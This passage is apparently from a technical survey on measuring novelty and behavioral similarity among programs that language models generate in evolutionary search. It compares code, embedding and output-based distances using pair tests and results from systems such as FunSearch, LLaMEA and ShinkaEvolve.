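One possible descriptor for the route programs is the share of moves that go to the nearest unvisited city, excluding the last move because only one city remains. Averaged over the two instances, base and its three rewrites score 1.00, outward 0.75, tail-swapped 0.50 and farthest 0. A program that always goes to the second-nearest city also scores 0, so it and farthest would compete for the same cell even though they follow different rules. A second feature, such as average move length, would separate them on most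 maps.

*HMACE* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes each program with 11 features. Five describe how the program runs, and for route-building programs these include detours, variation in the length of moves, and shortsightedness. The other six describe the code, including loops, branches and helper functions. The system places 25 center points in the feature space and assigns each program to the nearest one, because a grid with even three intervals per feature would have $3^{11}$ = 177,147 cells, far too many for a search that produces a few hundred programs.

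Adding code features brings back some false novelty. The restructured program has an extra loop and an extra branch, so it could fall in a different cell from the base even though their five runtime features are identical.

### Features of generated optimization algorithms

LLaMEA is a search system in which a language model writes complete algorithms for minimizing a mathematical function. Their trajectories contain every point they try and the function's value there. van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, reduced these records, which can hold 10,000 points each, to 11 features. Five of them were:

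| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exploration percentage | how spread out successive points are, compared with random points |
| Convergence rate | typical ratio of each error to the one before |
| Mean improvement | average gain when a point beats the best so far |
| Success rate | share of points that beat the best so far |
| Longest streak | most points in a row without an improvement |

To calculate the exploration percentage, they split the trajectory into chunks and divide the average distance between points in a chunk by the distance expected for random points, roughly

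$$D_{\text{rand}} = \bar{w}\sqrt{d/6}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average width of the search space and $d$ the number of dimensions. Their test functions had five dimensions, each 10 wide, so $D_{\text{rand}}$ is 9.13. A chunk with an average distance of 2.28 therefore scores 25%. The convergence rate is a geometric mean. Errors of 8, 4 and 1 have ratios of 0.50 and 0.25, which gives a rate of 0.35.

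Some of the 11 features measured almost the same thing. For instance, the exploitation percentage is 100 minus the exploration percentage. Such duplicates distort a distance computed from the features, because a trait that appears in three features counts three times. For one analysis, van Stein and colleagues kept only the five least correlated features, which the table lists.

They then divided this five-dimensional space into cells. Separate searches hardly ever visited the same cell when cells were 0.01 wide, but most were connected by shared cells when the width was 0.1. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, the finer grid has ten billion cells for about 3,000 generated algorithms, so almost every algorithm would count as new.

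The features also need a common scale. Suppose two algorithms have longest streaks of 3,000 and 3,100 points and success rates of 0.05 and 0.50. In raw numbers, the streak accounts for nearly all of the distance between the algorithms. If the features' standard deviations are 1,000 and 0.1, dividing by them changes the differences to 0.1 and 4.5, so the success rate accounts for nearly all of the distance. *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026) describes this kind of scaling in a version of LLaMEA that writes test functions instead of algorithms. The system measures features of each function's landscape and uses the distances between functions in those features to keep the population varied.

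Better algorithms tended to try points that were close together, explore fairly little and have a success rate of about 0.1. A search that rewards programs for differing in these features could therefore push them away from what works, much as Euclidean novelty did in Szubert and colleagues' experiments.

*Beyond Scalar Fitness* (Harell, 2026) extended the list to 32 features. One addition is directional persistence, the average cosine between consecutive moves, which is near 1 for a steady course, near 0 for a random walk and negative for a zigzag. Calculating all 32 features took about 39 seconds per algorithm, compared with 30 to 120 seconds for the evaluation. The original 11 took about 37 of the 39 seconds, mainly because two of them search for nearest neighbors among thousands of points. Seventeen of the new features together took less than a quarter of a second.

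Harell used the features as feedback for the language model rather than to measure the distance between programs. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) had already described feedback based on code features and suggested adding behavioral ones. Combining the two kinds of features cut the variation between Harell's runs about fivefold, with a smaller effect on average performance. But when the feedback included a direction for changing a behavioral feature, the median value moved that way in only 37% of cases. An edit changes code features directly, but its effect on a search of 10,000 points is hard to predict.

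Inflating a behavioral feature is easier than improving an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm keeps nearly all its points in a tight cluster near the center of the search space. If it spends every tenth evaluation on a random point and ignores the result, its exploration percentage rises from near 0 to about 14%. It would look more exploratory, even though its search is the same except for having a tenth fewer evaluations.

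## Tests of the measures against each other

A measure can work on one example and fail on the next, so a fair comparison requires applying several measures to the same programs. Researchers have done this with pairs of programs, with the best programs from repeated searches, and with programs written by language models that were trained differently.

### The pair test

A measure passes the pair test if it gives smaller distances to pairs of programs that behave the same than to pairs that behave differently. Few measures get every comparison right, so it helps to count. If $S$ is the set of same-behavior pairs and $D$ the set of different-behavior pairs, the share of correct comparisons is

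$$A = \frac{1}{|S|\,|D|}\sum_{s \in S}\sum_{d \in D}\Big([\mathrm{dist}(s) < \mathrm{dist}(d)] + \tfrac12\,[\mathrm{dist}(s) = \mathrm{dist}(d)]\Big)$$

so a tie counts as half. (Statisticians call this number the area under the ROC curve.) A share of 1 means that some threshold separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At 0, a novelty filter would do better if it rejected the programs furthest from the archive.

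Pairing the base route program with each of the other six gives three pairs of each kind, and so nine comparisons:

| Measure | Distances to the three copies | Distances to the three different programs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token distance | 0.23, 0.29, 0.38 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.22 | 0 of 9 |
| Tree distance, names ignored | 0.00, 0.26, 0.36 | 0.00, 0.08, 0.25 | 2.5 of 9 |
| Token distance on standard forms | 0.00, 0.00, 0.36 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.22 | 6 of 9 |
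| Links in the output routes | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 | 9 of 9 |
| BehaveSim | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.13, 0.31 | 9 of 9 |

Standard forms help the syntactic measures a lot, but the restructured program is still further from the base than all three programs that behave differently. These seven programs are deliberately tricky, though, and the syntactic measures may do better on a real archive.

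### Building the pairs from one's own archive

Anyone with an archive can run the same test on their own programs. The rewritten copies that help set an embedding threshold can also serve as same-behavior pairs. For different-behavior pairs, a mutation tool can make small edits to each original, such as turning a plus into a minus. The user runs all the programs on a thousand or more legal inputs, then keeps the rewrites whose outputs always match the original's and the mutants whose answers are still valid but often differ from the original's. Finally, the user computes the share of correct comparisons for each measure.

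Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, used a similar method to build LoCaL, a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs. They had GPT-4 optimize known solutions, for example by changing the data structure, and made mutants with an automatic tool. A fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs, supplied 1,000 to 2,000 inputs per pair. GPT-4 drafted the rules for legal inputs, and the researchers checked them by hand.

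| Variant of the original | Pairs | Average similarity of the code | Average share of equal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 465 | 0.64 | 0.985 |
| Mutated | 2,652 | 0.92 | 0.093 |

The result of a pair test depends heavily on where the different-behavior pairs come from. Dristi and Dwyer took 100 pairs of slow and fast solutions to the same problems as their same-behavior pairs. For the different-behavior pairs, they first combined solutions to different problems and then switched to mutants. Their score is the average similarity of the same-behavior pairs divided by that of the different-behavior pairs, so a measure needs more than 1 to pass:

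| Measure | Against solutions to other problems | Against mutants |
|---|---|---|
| CrystalBLEU | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBLEU | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CodeScore | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| CodeBERTScore | 1.25 | 0.90 |

(CodeBERTScore compares embeddings of single tokens. CodeScore is a model trained to estimate how often two programs return the same output.)

All four measures pass against unrelated programs and fail against mutants. CrystalBLEU is the best of the four on unrelated programs and the worst on mutants because it ignores common fragments, which are nearly all that unrelated programs share, whereas a mutant shares almost everything with its original. An archive holds programs for a single task, so the mutant column is closer to the comparisons a novelty filter has to make. However, the mutant test is harsh, and few mutants are ideas that anyone would want to keep, so it makes sense to add pairs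 of archived programs that use different approaches and report their results separately.

CodeBERTScore's 0.90 overstates its performance because the measure gives even unrelated programs an average similarity of 0.71, which keeps its ratio close to 1. The share of correct comparisons avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the distances.

When Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore on LoCaL pairs alone, its average error on held-out LoCaL pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.07, while its error on ordinary pairs rose only from 0.44 to 0.48. But when two programs in LoCaL are nearly identical, one is almost always a mutant that behaves differently, so a model could do well by learning that similar-looking code behaves differently. Such a model would be a terrible novelty filter because it would accept every lightly edited copy. Adding renamed copies to the training data would remove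 this shortcut.

Other tests gave similar results. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) summarizes a study in which Nikiema and colleagues tested measures based on text, structure, embeddings and language models. Several gave high similarity scores to code with different meanings.

### Zhang and Lu's 30 pairs

Zhang and Lu built a small benchmark that also separates what a program returns from how it gets there:

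| Type | Pairs | Code | Output | Procedure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | similar | same | different | searching a tree left branch first or right branch first |
| 2 | 3 | similar | different | different | going to the nearest or the farthest node |
| 3 | 6 | different | same | same | recursive and iterative bubble sort |
| 4 | 18 | different | same | different | quicksort and bubble sort |

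They report average similarities, which become distances when subtracted from 1:

| Measure | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Syntax tree | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Jina code embedding | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Full trace, compared by BLEU | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
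| Equal outputs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BehaveSim | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The pair test compares Type 3 pairs, where the distance should be small, with Type 2 pairs, where it should be large. Syntax trees give 0.24 for Type 3 and 0.00 for Type 2, and the Qwen3 embedding gives 0.13 and 0.07. Both rank the types in the wrong order, as do all the other code-based measures and the measure based on full traces. BehaveSim, which compares intermediate solutions, ranks them in the correct order, with 0.00 for Type 3 and 0.27 for Type 2.

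Zhang and Lu also list scores for each pair. Comparing each of the six Type 3 pairs with each of the three Type 2 pairs gives 18 comparisons. BehaveSim gets all 18 right, while CodeBLEU gets seven right and ties on one. BLEU, CrystalBLEU, syntax trees, CodeBERTScore, the Jina embedding and ROUGE (another measure of text overlap) get none right. Nine pairs is a small sample, but a measure that ordered them at random would have only a 1 in 84 chance of getting all 18 comparisons wrong.

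Checking for equal outputs also gets Types 2 and 3 exactly right, and it is much simpler than BehaveSim. But it gives a distance of zero to all 21 pairs in Types 1 and 4, so it can't distinguish quicksort from bubble sort. This matters only to a user who wants an archive of different procedures.

### What 30 pairs can and cannot settle

BehaveSim's perfect score on Type 3 is close to guaranteed. Zhang and Lu define behavior as the sequence of intermediate solutions, chose Type 3 pairs that go through the same sequence, and measured the distance between those sequences. The failures of the code-based measures don't depend on that definition, because Type 2 pairs also differ in their outputs, while Type 3 pairs do not. The benchmark is therefore better evidence against the code-based measures than for BehaveSim.

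The programs are also textbook algorithms, mostly for sorting, tree search, bin packing and shortest paths. The training data for embedding models probably included many versions of bubble sort, so the models may handle an unusual program produced by a search differently. Fourteen of the 18 Type 4 pairs combine the same six sorting algorithms, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests. The benchmark leaves out pairs that match in text, output and procedure, which excludes lightly padded copies, so none of the 30 pairs tests for the idle steps that can inflate BehaveSim.

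Jangra and Muresan object to some Type 1 cases, such as the two matrix multiplications that differ only in loop order. BehaveSim puts that pair 0.68 apart, further than 13 of the 14 pairs of sorting algorithms. The tasks differ, so the distances aren't strictly comparable, but a user who applied one threshold to both would accept the reordered loops as novel and reject most of the new sorting methods.

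They also ran other embedding models on the 30 pairs. One of them, CodeXEmbed, gave Types 2 and 3 the same average distance, 0.03. Jangra and Muresan then fine-tuned it on 14,195 pairs of C++ solutions that language models had graded for algorithmic similarity. Afterward, the averages were 0.13 for Type 3 and 0.15 for Type 2, so the model barely passes, even though the test programs were in Python. A gap of 0.02 on nine pairs is weak evidence, and changes in set-up can shift distances by more than that. For what appears to be the same Jina model, Zhang and Lu report a Type 1 distance of 0.01, and Jangra and Muresan report 0.07.

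Jangra and Muresan's own test is larger, with 700 pairs of C++ solutions and the majority verdict of six language models as the right answer. These were the shares of correct comparisons:

| Measure | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Graph of which statements depend on which | 0.577 |
| CodeXEmbed | 0.686 |
| CodeXEmbed after fine-tuning | 0.727 |

The fine-tuned model gets more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong, even though three of the six judges had also graded the training pairs, which probably favors it. These embeddings do better than guessing here, whereas the Jina model got every comparison wrong on Zhang and Lu's pairs. The likely reason for the difference is that most of the 700 pairs here were random pairs of human solutions, which rarely differ by a single word that reverses the program's behavior.

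### Code and behavior over 96 searches

Pair tests leave open what happens to a whole population as a search goes on. Kumar and colleagues studied this with Digital Red Queen, an algorithm that evolves programs for the game Core War. It starts from one human-written program. In each round, a language model evolves a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds, and the best one becomes the next champion. They ran the algorithm from 96 different starting programs and described each champion in two ways:

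- by its results, a vector of its scores in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs
- by its code, an embedding of the source text

Over the rounds, the results of the 96 champions became more alike, while their embeddings stayed as spread out as before. Someone who tracked only the embeddings would have missed this convergence between runs.

Kumar and colleagues call the convergence weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and if the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The results vector also describes behavior only loosely. Two programs that beat the same opponents with different strategies have the same vector, and two programs that beat nearly every opponent have nearly the same vector regardless of strategy. Some of the convergence may therefore just reflect better play, much as program outputs in Szubert and colleagues'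 experiments became more similar when the programs became more accurate.

The embeddings did contain some information about behavior. Kumar and colleagues trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, to predict a program's generality, which is the share of the 317 human programs that it beats or ties. On programs it had not seen, the probe accounted for almost half of the variation in generality from the embedding alone, with no need to run battles ($R^2$ of 0.442 with a small embedding model and 0.461 with a larger one).

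A probe can succeed where a distance fails because it can give more weight to the few directions that matter. Suppose the directions related to generality make up 4% of the total variance of the embeddings. If the variance in those directions falls by half, the total falls by only 2%, which is easy to miss. Cosine distance has the same weakness because it includes every coordinate, even those unrelated to behavior.

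Part of the probe's success may come from the names the language model gave its programs, such as "Spiral Bomber Optimized v22", because the embeddings cover the raw source. Average generality rose over the rounds, so version numbers would help predict it if they rose too. Repeating the test on code without names and comments would show how much of the 0.46 remains.

### Preference tuning and working programs

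Shypula and colleagues compared measures based on syntax, embeddings and outputs, using programs that language models wrote for their 108 open-ended prompts. They took 32 programs per prompt and ran them in an isolated environment, usually on at least ten inputs. Each program's signature consisted of its outputs and their data types, stored as text.

One comparison was between models trained on example answers and versions of them that reinforcement learning had then tuned toward preferred answers. Three such pairs of models from the Tulu 3 family, each with three styles of prompt, gave nine comparisons. The table shows effect sizes, meaning the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers mean that the preference-tuned models scored higher:

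| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +3.19 | |
| Variety of outputs | +2.49 | −3.12 |
| Variety of syntax subtrees | −2.43 | −0.28 |
| Variety of token sequences | −1.20 | +0.08 |
| Variety of embeddings | −2.29 | −2.25 |

The effects are very large, except for the two near zero, which are not statistically significant. Every p-value in the first column is 0.004, the lowest possible with this test for nine comparisons, so all nine must have had effects in the same direction. However, all nine comparisons come from one model family.

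With all programs included, preference tuning made the syntax less varied and the outputs more varied. Validity explains the reversal, because the output score in this column is the number of different signatures among valid programs, divided by 32. A model can therefore raise its score just by writing more programs that work. For example, a model that writes 10 valid programs with 10 different signatures scores 10/32. A model that writes 24 valid programs, where 11 share one signature and the other 13 each have their own, scores 14/32 despite the repetition.

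| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 10 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Different signatures divided by 32 | 10/32 = 0.31 | 14/32 = 0.44 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 45/45 = 1.00 | 221/276 = 0.80 |

The second model is more varied according to the count but less varied according to the pairwise score. Shypula and colleagues used the pairwise score when they compared only valid programs, because the count depends on how many programs there are. In that comparison, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the models they were tuned from.

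Each call to the model uses part of a search's budget, so the number of different working programs per 32 calls is a sensible measure for choosing a model. The pairwise score is better for judging an archive that has already excluded broken programs.

Embeddings have trouble with broken programs too. In a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1, the untuned model's programs were the most varied by embedding distance, although very few of them were valid. A filter based on embeddings could therefore treat a program that crashes as a new idea.

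### Which way the measures disagree

In the pair tests, code distances are too large for restructured programs and too small for programs with one decisive edit. Embedding distances make the same errors as text and tree distances, usually within a narrower range.

In whole populations, behavior more often becomes less varied while the code looks as varied as before. This happened in Digital Red Queen and among the valid programs in Shypula and colleagues' study, where syntactic variety barely changed and the outputs became much less varied. The opposite result, with less varied syntax and more varied outputs, appeared only when broken programs were included.

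The effect of preference tuning on syntax is unsettled. Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct solutions and found that subtree distance rose after preference tuning, while embedding distance fell. Each problem had a right answer, so correct solutions to it would all give the same outputs, and output signatures could not have shown which distance was more accurate.

On a task with many acceptable answers, if the average code distance stays steady during a search while the number of different output signatures among valid programs falls, the archive is probably filling up with rewrites of the same programs.

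## What each measure does to a program search

A distance that fails a pair test can still help a search if the language model rarely proposes programs for which the distance is wrong. Its practical value also depends on whether searches that use it find better programs.

### Three hundred changes in a row

Gurkan and colleagues, whose program skeletons keep only control flow and nesting, had a language model change a small program 300 times, each time starting from the previous result. They accepted every valid program regardless of what it did, so selection can't explain any repetition. The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs.

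In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93% of its changes returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The model also often repeated exact programs, and 71% of the chains contained fewer than 100 different ones. In one typical chain, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs.

Their language for steering an agent is small, but not that small. An older method that replaces random parts of a program visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons per chain from the same starting points. (Random parts are varied almost by definition, and nobody measured whether either method's programs did anything useful.)

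The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. These are averages over 30 chains each:

| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

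Rewording the prompt is therefore worth trying before adding a filter, although Gurkan and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could have very different effects. The model also mattered. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained only six programs, all with the same skeleton, while one from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning never repeated a program. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt, so these extremes are rough estimates.

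Different measures would score these chains very differently. With the last instruction in the table, about 249 of the 300 changes repeated an earlier program exactly, so any of the distances in the earlier sections would be zero for them. The other 51 or so nearly all share a skeleton and differ in details such as which way the agent turns. In an 11-token program, changing a left turn to a right turn gives a token distance of 0.09, so a filter with a threshold of 0.10 would reject the new program. A comparison of outputs would probably accept it. Gurkan and colleagues compared only code, so it is unclear how many of the 51 behaved differently.

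### What searches change

A real search gives the model scores and several example programs, and it selects among the results. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 such runs of 100 iterations each. The runs used four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and five language models. Six of the tasks were mathematical problems such as circle packing, and ten were programming contests.

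Exact copies seem to be much rarer in Pelleriti and colleagues' runs than in Gurkan and colleagues' chains. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs that had set a new best score in their run and sent the model each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs typically ran without errors and reached a median of 76% of the original score, but the median share of exact matches was zero. A check for identical text would therefore rarely detect that two programs came from the same prompt.

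In the median run, about 30% of the lines that the model added repeated a line it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Lines that returned typically did so five iterations after they were deleted. One search changed a cooling rate (which controls how quickly a random search settles down) from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few iterations later, and then repeated the cycle.

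Pelleriti and colleagues describe the repeated lines as identical byte for byte, but according to their appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. So the share of exact repeats could be well below 30%.

Distances between whole programs are poorly suited to detecting deleted lines that return, because other parts of the program have changed. Such lines returned in all four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, which has a novelty filter. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest filters that account for deleted code, or prompts that show the model what it has already removed.

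They also had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. Its labels matched a person's exactly on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits. Changing numerical settings was the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score:

- Edits that added or removed an external library had 3.58 times the odds of an improvement. (This figure rests on 104 edits and on the one label where agreement with the human annotator broke down.)
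- Edits that made the program more efficient had 1.61 times the odds.
- Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had 1.55 times the odds.

The next table shows roughly how three measures would score some of these edits.

| Edit | Token distance | Tree distance without names and numbers | Difference in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a cooling rate | near zero | zero | usually above zero |
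| Replace a full sort with a faster partial one | small | small | zero if the same items are chosen |
| Replace the whole method | large | large | usually large |

Syntactic measures would count most number tuning as copying. Output-based measures would count most efficiency gains as copying, except where the evaluator has a time limit and a faster program can use the extra time to find a better answer. Both kinds of edit were overrepresented among edits that set a new best score, number tuning by a factor of 1.32 and efficiency by 1.49. A strict filter based on either kind of measure would therefore discard some of the edits that improve on the best score.

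Comparing trajectories doesn't settle how much a changed number should matter. Zhang and Lu's benchmark includes two pairs of bin-packing programs. The programs in each pair have identical syntax trees and differ only slightly in their settings, but the BehaveSim distance is 0.10 for one pair and 0.41 for the other.

### Tuning numbers separately

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of a search's progress came from better numerical values in the code. They took programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out the tunable numbers, a median of six per program. A standard optimizer then tried 24 settings of those numbers for each program, eight chosen at random and 16 based on earlier results, without changing the rest of the code.

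Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. Of the 15 tuned programs compared with the run's final best score, 13 matched or beat it. In a search for well-spread points in a triangle, 100 iterations reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886.

On these mathematical tasks, then, the later part of a search was largely tuning numbers, which an optimizer does well. Using an optimizer for the tuning would also make novelty easier to measure, because a filter could ignore changed numbers without losing the gains from tuning. Calls to the language model could then be used for changes to the method. The filter would still need to keep list positions, such as the `-1` in `path[-1]`.

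### Two tests of the embedding filter

ShinkaEvolve's filter has had one favorable test and one unfavorable one. In the favorable one, Lange and colleagues compared three versions of their system on a single task, circle packing: no filter, an embedding filter with a threshold of 0.95, and the same filter with a language model as an additional judge. The embedding filter improved the search substantially, and the judge added only a little. They plot the results as curves but don't state the size of the gain or the number of runs.

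Sakarvadia and colleagues ran a broader test. They added similar filters to 12 simple search systems and applied them to five tasks. This table shows the average best score on the three tasks that ask for an algorithm (higher is better):

| Filter | Job scheduling | Data transfers | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −91.94 ± 2.75 | 0.0098 ± 0.0002 | 2.44 ± 0.08 |
| Similarity above 0.95 | −95.79 ± 2.98 | 0.0097 ± 0.0002 | 2.19 ± 0.38 |
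| The same, with a judge | −95.93 ± 2.82 | 0.0098 ± 0.0001 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
| Similarity above 0.80 | −91.68 ± 2.81 | 0.0097 ± 0.0001 | 2.34 ± 0.26 |
| The same, with a judge | −94.82 ± 2.75 | 0.0098 ± 0.0001 | 2.26 ± 0.30 |
| Exact copies only | −93.93 ± 3.34 | 0.0098 ± 0.0001 | 2.04 ± 0.44 |

Only the filter with the 0.80 threshold beat the unfiltered systems, and only on job scheduling, where its lead was much smaller than the spread in scores. No filter raised the average score on the other two tasks, finding a route through 100 cities and writing a prompt for math questions. The filters made the programs somewhat more varied on most tasks, but the extra variety didn't lead to better scores.

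The two studies measure search effort differently, which may explain much of their disagreement. Lange and colleagues count the programs a search evaluates, so proposals the filter rejects don't count. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave every search the same number of language-model tokens, and a rejected proposal uses as many of those as an accepted one. Their filters also decide only whether a program may join the population that supplies later prompts. Under these conditions, the main benefit of a filter designed to save evaluations can't appear in the results.

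The average similarity between programs on job scheduling was 0.98, so a filter with a threshold of 0.80 should keep nearly everything out of the population. The model would then see much the same few programs throughout the search. If the search did about as well with the filter as without it, the contents of the population can't have mattered much on this task.

The average on circle packing was lower even with the filter that removes only exact copies, at 2.04 instead of 2.44. Removing copies may do some harm, because extra copies of the best program make it a parent more often. But the spread was 0.44, so much of the difference could be chance.

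Starting from better programs helped consistently. Programs found early in a run predicted its final result, so Sakarvadia and colleagues used part of the budget to generate independent proposals and began the main search from the best of these. They used 15 starting programs and a similarity threshold of 0.98. When they added this stage to ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and a third system, scores rose by 2% to 21%. A distance may therefore be more useful for picking varied starting programs than for enforcing variety throughout the search, though this experiment can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of starting with good programs.

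A filter also doesn't force a search to leave its starting point. When Lange and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve strong solutions to ten programming contests, it improved them by about 2.3% on average, but the changes stayed close to the original algorithms.

### Sorting programs by behavior

Zhang and Lu built BehaveSim into two existing search systems. FunSearch, one of the first systems of this kind, keeps its programs on separate islands, and a new program normally joins its parent's island. In the modified version, it joins the island whose programs behave most like it on average. The other system, EoH (Evolution of Heuristics), has a single population, and Zhang and Lu added low similarity to the best program as a second goal alongside the score. Neither modified system uses BehaveSim to reject programs.

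Each version ran three times per task with GPT-5-Nano. Every run evaluated 2,000 programs, or 10,000 for the admissible set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of vectors that meets certain rules. For that problem and the traveling salesman problem, the scores below are percentage gaps to the best known solution, so lower is better. For circle packing, they are sums of radii, so higher is better.

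| System and task | Original | With BehaveSim | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, admissible sets | 5.84 ± 0.55 | 5.24 ± 1.05 | 0.9 |
| FunSearch, traveling salesman | 25.22 ± 0.56 | 17.37 ± 0.23 | 22 |
| FunSearch, circle packing | 2.6259 ± 0.0051 | 2.6293 ± 0.0026 | 1.0 |
| EoH, admissible sets | 5.99 ± 0.20 | 5.33 ± 0.85 | 1.3 |
| EoH, traveling salesman | 18.86 ± 0.20 | 16.55 ± 2.80 | 1.4 |
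| EoH, circle packing | 2.5724 ± 0.0482 | 2.6263 ± 0.0054 | 1.9 |

The ratios in the last column are rough calculations from the reported means and standard deviations. With three runs of each version, a ratio needs to reach about 2.8 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the ratio for FunSearch on the traveling salesman problem is above that, and it is well above. For EoH on the same problem, the modified version's runs varied by more than the average gain. Still, all six differences favor BehaveSim, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if BehaveSim had no effect and the comparisons were independent.

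The large FunSearch gain isn't clearly due to BehaveSim, because two other things changed as well:

- The original system copies one template program to every island. The new version first samples 100 programs and groups them by behavior, which gives it a broader start.
- The original system takes both example programs in a prompt from the same island. The new version sometimes takes them from two different islands.

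Results on the admissible set problem improved as Zhang and Lu raised the share of prompts that mixed islands from zero to one half, and were much worse without the initial grouping. Sakarvadia and colleagues' results also suggest that a better start can help by itself.

A fairer test would keep the 100 starting programs and the mixed prompts but group programs by token distance or embeddings instead. Zhang and Lu didn't run that test, so grouping by code might have worked just as well.

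By BehaveSim's own measure, programs were more alike within islands and less alike across islands than in the original FunSearch. This is expected of a system that sorts programs by that measure.

Yazdani and colleagues show that a successful system can also group programs by embeddings. Their system, ATLAS, clusters its archive by an embedding of each program's name, description and code, and redraws the clusters as the archive grows. It divides its effort among three jobs: improving the best program, separately improving a representative of each of the other clusters, and combining programs from different clusters. The second job gives an idea like the spiral circle layout a few rounds of tuning before it has to compete with the grid.

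On four optimization problems, ATLAS beat several systems that write only one component of an algorithm, as well as one that writes whole algorithms. Single runs also ended with several programs that had similar scores, and reading their code showed that they used different main methods. But ATLAS differs from its competitors in much more than its archive (for example, it has the language model repair programs that fail), so its wins are little evidence of how much the embedding distance contributes.

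### When novelty doesn't go with success

The most direct evidence against rewarding novelty comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared 15 language models on eight tasks. Every search used the same loop, with 30 generations and two runs for each model and task. The models wrote bin-packing programs in two tasks, formulas as Python functions in another two, and routes or prompts in the other four.

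Their novelty score is the distance from a new solution to the nearest earlier one, which is the usual formula with $k = 1$. They compared routes by shared links, prompts by embeddings, and programs and formulas by their outputs on fixed inputs. Then they tested how well several properties of a search predicted its best final score across 119 combinations of model and task:

| Predictor | Standardized effect | Variation explained |
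|---|---|---|
| Average novelty | −0.027 | 0.1% |
| Novelty at the start | −0.042 | 0.2% |
| Model's score without any search | 0.322 | 10.3% |
| Share of generations that set a new best | 0.445 | 19.8% |

Both novelty effects are so close to zero that they could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of success was how often a search improved on its best score, but that is almost the same thing as success. A more informative, related result is that models did better when their new solutions often beat the parent solutions. Zhang and colleagues call these models "local refiners".

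Within a search, novelty helped under some conditions. For each generation, they compared the chance of a new best score with the novelty of the solutions and with how widely these were spread out. If $H$ is the spread in standard deviations from its average, the estimated effect of one standard deviation more novelty is

$$0.070 - 0.090\,H$$

The effect of novelty is 0.16 when the solutions are close together ($H = -1$) and −0.02 when they are widely spread ($H = 1$). Unusual variations seem to help a search that is concentrated on a good region, but not one that is already scattered. At average spread, novelty had almost no effect on the next generation's chance of a new best score.

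This is limited evidence about novelty filters. The comparison is between models, and weak models may produce solutions that are both strange and bad. No search in the main comparison tried to increase novelty. The loop also gave unusual solutions little chance to lead to better ones, because it drew parents only from the top 20% of the population and kept only the highest-scoring solutions, with no islands or cells to preserve the rest.

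The measure may also have hidden an effect on the bin-packing tasks. It can place two programs far apart even if they always choose the same bin, as it did with programs P and Q. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were also fairly old, and newer ones may vary their solutions in more useful ways.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Many of the differences in this section are small compared with the variation between runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Evolution or Illusion?* by running three search systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and the same language model throughout.

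A user who can afford several runs cares about the best of them. Suppose $n$ runs end with scores $m_1 \le m_2 \le \dots \le m_n$. The expected best score among $k$ of these runs, picked at random, is

$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, m_i$$

because $m_i$ is the best of the group exactly when the other $k-1$ runs come from the $i-1$ runs below it. For example, if four runs score 2.50, 2.55, 2.60 and 2.63, the expected score of one run is 2.57 and the expected best of two is (2.55 + 2 × 2.60 + 3 × 2.63)/6 = 2.61.

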